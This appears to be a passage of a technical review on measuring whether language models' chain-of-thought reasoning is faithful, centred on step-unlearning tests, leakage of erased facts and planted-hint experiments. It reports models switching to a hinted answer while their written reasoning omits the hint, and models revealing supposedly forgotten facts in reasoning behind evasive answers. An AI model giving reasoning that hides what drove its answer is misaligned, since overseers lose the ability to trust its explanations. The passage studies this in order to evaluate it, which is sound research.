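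Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, put the indirect questions to the unlearned models themselves. They define forget quality as the share of its original accuracy that a model lost:

$$\text{FQ} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

The evaluation compared direct questions with six kinds of indirect ones. A chained question joins two facts, such as a person's country and the continent it lies in. A backward question states that a consequence is false and asks the model to reject the premise. An elimination question rules out all but one candidate and leaves the model to find it. The table gives forget quality for NPO, in percent.

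| Model | Direct | Chained | Backward | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.4 | 25.3 | 51.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.9 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 15.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions but only 27% on backward ones, while Qwen3-14B lost more on backward questions than on direct ones. In all three models, elimination questions were much less affected than direct questions. Qian and colleagues also report that knowledge suppressed by unlearning was often easier to recover through indirect questions than through direct ones.

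The elimination result matters for FUR because all its questions are multiple choice. A model that has lost the fact behind the correct option may still retain enough information to reject the others. Part of the result may be an artefact, since ruling out candidates also makes a correct guess more likely, and correct guesses lower the measured forgetting. But a model can also guess between a few options in FUR.

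### Erased content in written reasoning

Some newer models write out long reasoning before every answer, which gives them more room to recall related facts and work back to an erased one. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) describes earlier work on R-TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors for such models. In that work, a model could state the facts it was supposed to have forgotten in its reasoning, yet give an evasive final answer.

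In their own tests on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, content they had tried to erase also appeared in the answers. After they applied gradient ascent to the written reasoning alone, 81% of the final answers on the largest forget set still contained facts the model was meant to forget. The best of the four general-purpose methods, which trains a model to reason its way to "I don't know", still left such facts in about a third of the answers on the smallest forget set.

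R²MU, a method designed for reasoning models, removed almost all the forgotten content from both places. But 95% to 100% of the model's replies to questions about the forgotten authors were incoherent, and many never reached an answer. A changed answer from such a model would not be evidence of how it originally reasoned.

Maccoby and Wang's method, REDaCT, does not change the model's weights. When a separate classifier detects a sentence that reveals forgotten content, the model resumes from the text before that sentence, with an added signal that steers it towards a refusal. The weights still contained all the forgotten facts, yet none appeared in the final answers, so a fact's absence from the output is not evidence that it was erased.

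Forgotten content that appears in the reasoning is also harder to interpret than it seems. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (May 2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and taught it to restate the author's biography in its reasoning. They then applied NPO to the answers only. When they gave the model the first six words of each phrase, the whole phrase appeared in its reasoning for 83% of authors and in its answer for 60%.

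The answers evidently depended on what the model had just written, so the 23-point gap did not measure only facts that the weights still held and the answers no longer revealed. Li and colleagues tested this by keeping the weights fixed and replacing the model's reasoning with a short neutral sentence. The phrase then appeared in only 37% of answers, and in 20% when there was no reasoning at all.

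A second training run with a different random seed produced a similar gap of 18 points. But replacing the reasoning had the opposite effect, raising the share of answers with the phrase from 68% to between 98% and 100%. In this run the weights still held nearly all the phrases, and the model's own reasoning had kept some of them out of its answers.

Li and colleagues also looked at the 14 cases in the first run where the phrase appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 12 of them, the answer repeated the opening words from the question and stopped. Unlearning seems to have taught the model to end its answers early, while the reasoning, which the training never targeted, continued as before.

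On a second model, the software often could not find the marker that separates the reasoning from the answer. Treating all of that output as the answer gave a gap of −92 points, and treating it all as reasoning gave +92. Li and colleagues conclude that a positive gap neither establishes nor rules out hidden memory. Their study is small and uses facts added in a short round of training, but one counterexample is enough to show that the gap is unreliable.

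The experiment also matters for FUR, because a reasoning model's answer after an empty reasoning section is its closest equivalent to a direct answer. With the weights unchanged, leaving out the reasoning lowered the rate from 60% to 20% in one run and raised it from 68% to 98% in the other. FUR checks that the direct and reasoned answers agree before unlearning, but they may no longer agree afterwards.

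### What the direct answer leaves out

Tutek and colleagues ask for a direct answer so that no written text can supply the erased content. The studies of reasoning models support this choice, since a model that reasons first may reconstruct the fact or find a way to the answer without it. But asking for a direct answer rules out only written reasoning. The network can still deduce the answer internally, use another copy of the fact or compensate for the damage.

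The general framework behind FUR also allows a second version, in which both models reason before answering and researchers compare their answers and arguments. FF-hard does not use this version. It covers only questions on which the original model's two answers match, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also notes.

The published figures for Phi-3-mini on Sports show how many questions this restriction can exclude. Unlearning changed 53.99% of the answers and inserted mistakes changed 52.15%. Both percentages fit a sample of 163 questions. The full set had 228, so 65 are missing, presumably because the model's answers with and without reasoning disagreed. Each question has two options, so whenever reasoning changed an answer, it either corrected it or made it wrong. The model's 18-point gain from reasoning is a net gain of about 41 correct answers, so reasoning must have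 corrected about 53 of the missing answers and spoiled about 12.

FUR tests none of those 65 questions, so the written reasoning could matter a great deal on them even if the FF-hard score on the other 163 is low.

The same restriction would exclude most long calculations. A model may need to write down intermediate results because it cannot hold them all internally, and the text is then part of the computation. Tests that edit the text are better suited to such cases, because the model has fewer ways to reach the answer without it.

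Tutek and colleagues suggest that future work could include the excluded questions if models that reason after unlearning change their answers consistently. Researchers could also unlearn a step, delete it from the original chain of thought, and give the altered model the rest of the chain to read. This would prevent the model from writing new reasoning to get around the missing step, though later sentences in the chain often repeat or imply it.

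### Whether larger models have more routes

In Mitsuhashi and colleagues' controls, unlearning real reasoning steps changed only slightly more of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers than unlearning irrelevant text did. They suggest that larger models may have more "detour reasoning paths", but do not test this.

Larger models plausibly have more routes to an answer, because a model that knows more facts has more ways to support one. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted such routes in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. They took 100 facts about the Harry Potter books that each of two models knew, choosing the ones with the most support. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model knew an average of 28 chains of other facts that led to each target fact, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model knew 32. They did not test smaller models, so their counts cannot show that the number grows with size.

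Wu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. At the same level of accuracy, NPO had a recall of 0.18 and 0.38 on two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and 0.70 and 0.44 on two with 7 and 8 billion. So unlearning a fact removed more of its support in the larger models. Wu and colleagues suspect that larger models represent the connections between facts better. If this trend continued up to 70 billion parameters, unlearning would leave a smaller share of the model's original detours, though it might still leave more in total than in a smaller model.

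Other routes to the answer would also have to be very common to explain the drop in the corrected rate from 18% in the 8-billion model to about 2% in the 70-billion model. If both models used their stated steps equally often, the larger one would need another route on almost nine in ten of the questions where losing the step changed the smaller model's answer. At the upper end of the margin of error, it would still need one on about six in ten. Weaker unlearning, less faithful reasoning or answers with wider margins could explain the drop just as well.

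To test this directly, researchers could tune the unlearning separately for each model and count the supporting facts behind each question. If the large model scores low because it reaches answers by other routes, its answers should still change on questions where it knows few other relevant facts. If they rarely change there either, other routes are not the main reason for the low score.

### Telling redundancy from unfaithfulness

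Unlearning several facts together can reveal routes that unlearning them one at a time would miss. On the Eminem question, researchers could unlearn his profession alone, the age of Olympiad contestants alone, and then both. The table shows the expected results if the unlearning erases the facts completely and does no other damage.

| What the model needs for (B) | Without his profession | Without the contestants' age | Without both |
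|---|---|---|---|
| His profession | Changes | Stays | Changes |
| The contestants' age | Stays | Changes | Changes |
| Either fact | Stays | Stays | Changes |
| Both facts | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Neither fact | Stays | Stays | Stays |

FUR runs only the first of these tests, because the model's chain of thought never mentions the contestants' age. It therefore cannot distinguish a model that can use either fact from one that needs only the age or one that needs neither fact.

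Testing every combination of steps would take 15 altered models for a chain of four steps and 255 for a chain of eight. Unlearning the whole chain at once takes only one more altered model and would show whether other steps can make up for a removed one. It would not remove supporting facts that are missing from the written chain. Wang and colleagues search for those by prompting the model about related people and things, and by extracting further candidates from its internal activations. The search took about 80 seconds per target, but it covered relationships between fictional characters, which are easier to list than the reasons why a rapper might do badly at mathematics.

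The larger problem is the damage that unlearning causes. Wang and colleagues compared unlearning the target alone, with every supporting fact they had found, and with a selected few. They chose the few by looking for a minimum cut, a set of facts that breaks every chain while removing as little as possible. For example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because Arthur is the father of both, or because Molly is the mother of both. Removing one fact about Arthur and one about Molly breaks both chains and leaves the other two facts intact. Where there is a choice, the method removes the facts for which the model's confidence is lowest.

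The table shows the results for NPO combined with ordinary training on a retain set. The first number in each cell is how far unlearning weakened the supporting chains, where 1 is complete. The second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Facts unlearned | Gemma, 31B | Qwen, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.555 / 0.948 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.947 / 0.613 |
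| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 / 0.844 | 0.883 / 0.891 |

Removing all the support from Gemma changed four in five of its answers about nearby facts. With plain NPO and no retain set, removal changed all of them and reduced the model's score on a reasoning benchmark to zero. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage, but on Gemma it also left much of the support in place. It worked far better on Qwen but still changed 11% of nearby answers, and FUR would need to separate that damage from the effect it is meant to measure. A fair control would be to unlearn the same number of equally familiar but irrelevant facts together.

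A changed answer also becomes less informative as the forget set grows. If researchers erase everything that favours (B), the answer will probably change regardless of the model's original reasoning. The result would show that the answer depended on something in the set, but not that it depended on the stated step.

Even a perfect joint test could not show which fact the model originally used. Suppose it answered (B) because of the contestants' age and would have used Eminem's profession only if the age had been erased. Its written explanation would then be unfaithful. But erasing either fact alone would leave the answer unchanged, and erasing both would change it, just as if the model had used his profession and would have used the age only as a fallback. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to examine the original model as it answers, before erasing anything, and find out which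 fact its components use.

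## Whether the scores agree with other tests of faithfulness

If FUR measures faithfulness, its scores should match other signs of faithfulness. Tutek and colleagues compared only the overall rates from FUR and from a test that inserts mistakes into the reasoning. Later researchers have run FUR on reasoning that failed another faithfulness test, and have trained models to do better on one test and then measured them on others. Researchers can also check faithfulness tests on models whose reason for an answer is known because an experimenter put it there.

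### Planted hints

In the planted-hint test, a model first answers a question normally. The experimenter then adds a hint that points to a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). If the model switches to (A), the hint presumably caused the switch. The test counts the model's reasoning as faithful if it acknowledges the hint's influence and unfaithful otherwise.

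*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, December 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that the coin would meet resistance and probably sink, and answered no. When given a professor's hint that favoured yes, it wrote that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along, and answered yes without mentioning the professor.

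Besides this hint, they tried a tag in the prompt that gave the answer and black squares that marked an option. They tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Google's small Gemma-3-4B on OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and the easier ARC questions. In every combination, when a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning left out the hint at least about 80% of the time.

They then ran FUR on the chains that left out the hint, with the hint still in the prompt. As usual, FUR could test only chains where the direct answer matched the reasoned one. The table totals their results across all datasets and hints.

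| Model | Chains that left out the hint | Chains FUR could test | Chains FUR called faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 | 400 | 304 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 | 122 | 94 (77%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 | 3,155 | 809 (26%) |

For Llama-3.2-3B, FUR found at least one influential step in 57% to 97% of the testable chains, depending on the dataset and hint. The figure for Llama-3-8B is based on few cases, mainly because the hints often made that model write no reasoning. Gemma's lower figure does not necessarily mean its reasoning was less faithful, because the score also depends on the strength of unlearning. In the runs used to choose Gemma's learning rate, its FF-hard on the ARC questions rose from 3% at the lowest rate to 100% at the highest.

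Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a model can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. It can report only some of what produced its answer. The professor's hint may have led the model to think about how easily mercury flows, and that thought may then have supported the answer. On this view, both tests could be right about the same chain, since one checks for a missing cause and the other checks the causes the model wrote down.

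But FUR's classifications of these chains may be wrong. In Mitsuhashi and colleagues' control tasks, unlearning irrelevant text changed about 46% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers. This allows only a rough comparison with the hinted chains, because the prompts and some of the datasets differ. On the two datasets that both studies used, FUR classified 88% of the hinted chains as faithful on OpenBookQA and 82% on StrategyQA, while unlearning irrelevant text changed about 42% of answers on each. If hints left the rate of collateral damage unchanged, such damage could not account for most of the faithful classifications.

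Hints may well raise that rate, though. The model had rejected the hinted option when it reasoned without the hint, and one added line switched its answer, so a small disturbance might switch it back. In ordinary FUR runs, the same model scored about 69% on OpenBookQA and 71% on StrategyQA, which is lower than the score for chains that were unfaithful by the hint test. If both tests measured the same property, those unfaithful chains should have scored lower than ordinary ones. Fragile answers would explain the difference, but this is untested because Zaman and Srivastava did not unlearn irrelevant text with the hints in place.

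Their experiment also can't show whether FUR gives higher scores to chains that acknowledge the hint, because they ran it only on chains that left the hint out. That comparison would best show whether the two tests agree. Llama-3.2-3B acknowledged the hint in only 10 of 755 chains, too few to compare, but Gemma acknowledged the professor in 324, which would be enough.

A language model sorted the chains by whether they acknowledged the hint, but in a sample of 100 it detected only 31% of the acknowledgements that people had found. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the analysis on chains that contained no words from the hint, and the results hardly changed.

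### Omitted hints and the hint's influence

To support the idea that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, they generated 128 chains for each question and asked how likely a model was to acknowledge the hint at least once in $k$ attempts. If $n$ chains switched to the hinted answer and $c$ of them acknowledged the hint, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's hint, Gemma's figure approached 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. The figure barely rose with the other two hints. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting, and argue that if faithfulness occurred at random, the figure would have grown similarly for all the hints.

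However, the figure has to rise with more attempts if any of a model's chains acknowledge the hint. If 10% of them do, the chance of getting at least one in 16 attempts is 81%. If 0.1% do, the chance is under 2%, and the curve looks flat. The different curves could therefore reflect different base rates. Finding one chain in 16 that acknowledges the hint also doesn't make the chain a user reads any more faithful.

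They also tested whether reasoning that omits the hint can still carry its influence. They took the reasoning a model had written with the hint, $c_h$, and placed it after the original question without the hint, $x$. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer and $c$ is the original reasoning, the indirect effect of the hint is

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

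For the professor's hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the written text influenced the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. But as with inserted mistakes, the model may have followed text that it would not otherwise have relied on.

### Training on one test and measuring with another

Jingyi Sun, Qianli Wang and colleagues introduced FaithMATE in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (May 2026). FaithMATE trains a model to score higher on one faithfulness test, then measures the model's scores on others. If two tests measure the same property, training on one should improve the score on the other.

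For each question, FaithMATE has the model write 40 chains of thought and scores them with the chosen test. It then trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or, with Direct Preference Optimization, to prefer that chain to the lowest-scoring one.

Four contextual tests alter the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. A fifth, CC-SHAP, compares which words in the prompt influence the answer with which words influence the reasoning. It was too slow to use in training, so it was used only for measurement. The measure of parametric faithfulness was the share of reasoning steps whose unlearning changes the direct answer. The experiments covered Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

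Training on a contextual test raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the parametric test raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun, Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of faithfulness go together and that parametric training transfers more consistently.

The second conclusion depends on leaving the Llama model that learned by imitation out of the LogiQA count. That model was excluded because it did exceptionally badly on the contextual tests, where four of its five scores fell. Including it changes the LogiQA count to 24 of 30 and the total to 48 of 60, or 80%, compared with 83% in the other direction, so neither direction is clearly more consistent.

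The improvements were also small. On OpenBookQA, where the parametric score started between 0.14 and 0.22, training on filler raised it by an average of 0.040, or four additional influential steps per hundred. Training on the parametric score itself raised it by only 0.048, and training on inserted mistakes raised it by 0.010. Training on the parametric score raised the four text-editing scores, which range from −1 to 1, by an average of 0.007 on OpenBookQA and 0.017 on LogiQA.

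The cases are not fully independent, because the ten trained versions for each model and dataset share one untrained baseline. If that baseline happened to be low, all ten would look better. Gemma on LogiQA is a clear exception to the average result. Five of the eight versions trained on contextual tests had lower parametric scores, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for all five.

The chains that the tests selected before any training are better evidence of agreement. The parametric test and a given contextual test selected the same best chain for 15% to 25% of questions, whereas independent selections from 40 chains would match only about 2.5% of the time. This overlap could reflect faithfulness, or it could reflect a surface feature of the text, such as a sentence that names the chosen option. Replacing such a sentence with filler removes a strong cue, and unlearning it may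 directly make the option less likely.

### Whether such training rewards fragile answers

FaithMATE has no irrelevant-text control, so an increase in its parametric score could come from more collateral damage. Its method of selecting chains offers some protection, because all 40 chains for a question come from the same model, and that model's direct answer does not depend on which chain it wrote. A fragile answer therefore does not favor one chain over the others.

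Within a question, however, the method would favour chains whose sentences do more damage when unlearned. Sentences that repeat the question's vocabulary probably do, given the results of the shuffled-text control. Training also changes the model. If it narrowed the margins of the direct answers, the parametric score would rise even without a change in the model's use of its reasoning.

One of the largest increases is hard to interpret for this reason. The question is what a person can see, and the correct option is a written message. Both before and after training, Qwen2.5-7B cited the given fact that seeing is for sensing visual things, then went through the same four options in nearly the same words, but its parametric score rose by 0.77. The model may have begun to use knowledge that it had previously only recited, or its answer may have become easier for any unlearning to change. Unlearning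 irrelevant sentences in both the trained and untrained models would help distinguish these explanations.

Some of the gains may come from training in general. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose in every configuration, so the training changed more than faithfulness. Sun, Wang and colleagues also merged trained models by adding their weight changes together. One merger combined a Llama model trained on inserted mistakes with one trained on paraphrasing, and it scored 0.21 on the test that cuts the reasoning short. The separate models had scored 0.12 and 0.15, and neither had trained on that test. Training models on randomly chosen reasoning chains and measuring how far their scores rise would be a useful control.

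In her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun describes FaithMATE as a way to diagnose how the tests relate to one another. This does not validate any one of them, since two tests can agree by making the same mistakes.

### Models with a known reason

To validate a test directly, researchers need cases where they know why the model gave its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create such cases by editing facts. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edited one version of a model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. For the first version, "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation and "she is a lawyer" is an unfaithful one.

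A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Over $N$ such pairs, the measure is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(F(\text{faithful}_i) > F(\text{unfaithful}_i)\right)$$

where $F$ is the score from the test under examination. Choosing at random gives 0.5, provided there are no ties.

Zaman and Srivastava evaluated seven tests with this measure, including CC-SHAP and the four that edit the written reasoning. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several facts. No test beat 0.5 in every setting. Paraphrasing did so most reliably, with significant results in five of the eight settings. On the questions that needed several facts, no test was significantly better than chance. Results also varied between models. On fact checking, the filler test scored 0.82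 for Qwen but 0.28 for Gemma.

Tests with yes-or-no verdicts score badly because a tie counts as a failure. For Qwen on fact checking, the yes-or-no version of the filler test scored 0.008, against 0.82 for the version that measures the change in probability. FF-hard is also a yes-or-no score, so a fair comparison would need a graded score for FUR, such as FF-soft.

### When the edit fails

These results depend on the edits working, because if the model doesn't use the new fact, the explanation labelled faithful may have nothing to do with its answer. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by comparing how likely the two explanations were under the edited model, expecting the faithful one to be more likely. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs.

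The analogy task asks the model to complete phrases such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with the right country. One version of the model keeps the real capitals, and the other is edited so that some countries have a different capital. The edited version should reach "France" only because Paris is a city there. The edits failed, and Zaman and Srivastava suspect this is because they contradict very well-known facts.

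Failed edits can make a good test look bad. Let $e$ be the share of pairs with the correct label and $a$ the share of pairs that the test truly ranks correctly. If the wrong labels are reversed and unrelated to the test's mistakes, then

$$D = ea + (1-e)(1-a)$$

When $e$ is 0.5, every test scores 0.5, however good it is. When $e$ is 0.4, a perfect test scores 0.4 and a test that is always wrong scores 0.6. On analogies, CC-SHAP scored 0.94 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen when applied to reasoning written before the answer. Because the labels are so uncertain, we can't tell much from these figures about how well CC-SHAP works on either model.

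Even a successful check is weak evidence. The main experiments made the edit by adding a sentence to the prompt, without changing the weights. A model will assign a higher probability to an explanation that repeats its prompt, whether or not it uses the new fact to answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, which edits facts in the weights, on three of the tasks. For Qwen on fact checking, switching to MEMIT lowered the score for cutting the reasoning short from 0.75 to 0.48 and the filler score from 0.82 to 0.46. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two methods' results on that task, which they see as strong agreement. But two of the eight scores were close to zero under both methods, and without those two the correlation is about −0.37.

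### Whether FUR has passed such a test

FUR was not among the seven tests. It would not work with the new fact in the prompt, because unlearning changes the weights and the model could still read the fact. Researchers would have to insert the fact by editing the weights instead. In the version that treats Rihanna as a researcher, they could then unlearn "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" in one copy of the model and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" in another. If FUR works, the first copy should be more likely to change its answer. Because the two sentences share most of their words, this would also be a demanding control for collateral damage.

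Success in such a test would not show how well FUR works on ordinary reasoning. Like Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, planted facts may be easier to erase than facts learned in pretraining, and MEMIT's fixed format rules out planting a whole line of reasoning.

In her thesis, Sun mentions Gur-Arieh and colleagues' (2026) newer framework with known answers, but notes that its labels, like those of Zaman and Srivastava, depend on the chosen tasks and interventions. It is unclear whether anyone has scored FUR on this or a similar framework, so FUR's accuracy on cases where the answer is known is still an open question.

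### Step unlearning as a training signal

A method's usefulness can also be evidence that it works. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (October 2026), Li, Bai and colleagues used step unlearning to teach models to reason more briefly. Models trained to reason at length often repeat themselves or keep checking an answer they already have. Li and colleagues wanted to identify the steps that mattered, so that training could shorten the rest.

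Their score differs from FUR's because a step in a mathematical solution often depends on earlier results. They keep the question and all the steps before step $n$, written $h_n$, in the prompt. The original model gives the answer it would choose at that point, $a_n$. They then unlearn step $n$ and measure how much the model's confidence in that answer changes:

$$c_n = \left|\ell_{\text{before}}(a_n \mid h_n) - \ell_{\text{after}}(a_n \mid h_n)\right|$$

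Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A rise in confidence counts as much as a fall. Li and colleagues labelled the top 40% of steps as important, then trained a second model to predict these labels to avoid unlearning every step during the main training. The main training rewarded correct, short solutions. It reinforced unimportant steps less when a solution did well, and protected important steps from the penalty when a correct solution was too long.

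The next table shows average accuracy and length on six sets of math problems. The middle row for each model shows an earlier method, TLMRE, which uses the same form of length reward but no step scores.

| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 54.5 | 7,754 |
| 1.5B | Length reward | 62.2 | 4,046 |
| 1.5B | Length reward and step scores | 62.9 | 3,319 |
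| 7B | None | 69.4 | 6,557 |
| 7B | Length reward | 73.7 | 4,233 |
| 7B | Length reward and step scores | 73.9 | 2,491 |

The larger model's responses became 62% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 4.5 points. Most of the accuracy gain also appears with the length reward alone, so the step scores seem mainly to shorten responses.

In a test on the smaller model, Li and colleagues also replaced unlearning with a simpler edit to the written text. Accuracy was similar, but the responses were longer, and a combined score for accuracy and length fell from 0.90 to 0.80. Unlearning therefore gave a better training signal, but the edit provided much of the same benefit.

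One of their checks bears on whether the scores measure importance. They took 50 correct solutions by the 7-billion-parameter model and deleted the lowest-scoring steps from the text. Accuracy generally stayed higher than when they chose steps by the model's attention or by its uncertainty while writing them. A score obtained by changing the weights therefore predicted the effect of changing the text, and FUR's overall rates cannot show this kind of agreement. The sample is small, and the result does not apply directly to FUR because this scoring method leaves earlier reasoning in the prompt.

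Another check is close to circular. Unlearning high-scoring steps changed more answers than unlearning low-scoring ones, but the high-scoring steps had scored high because unlearning them shifted the model's confidence. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar after both kinds of unlearning, so they probably didn't differ in general damage. Like FUR's specificity, this accuracy is a poor measure of damage close to the question itself. Such damage may be more likely in mathematics. Sun, Wang and colleagues avoided code and mathematics because numbers and operators recur everywhere, so suppressing them might disrupt the same operations in other problems.

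Training can also tolerate errors that would make a measurement wrong. If collateral damage added the same amount to every step's score, the top 40% of steps would stay the same, and so would the training. But the same damage would distort FF-hard, because it would change more answers. A score can therefore rank steps well enough to shorten a model's reasoning and still give the wrong figure for how often that reasoning is faithful. Li and colleagues note that the meaning of their score depends on how effective and selective the unlearning is.
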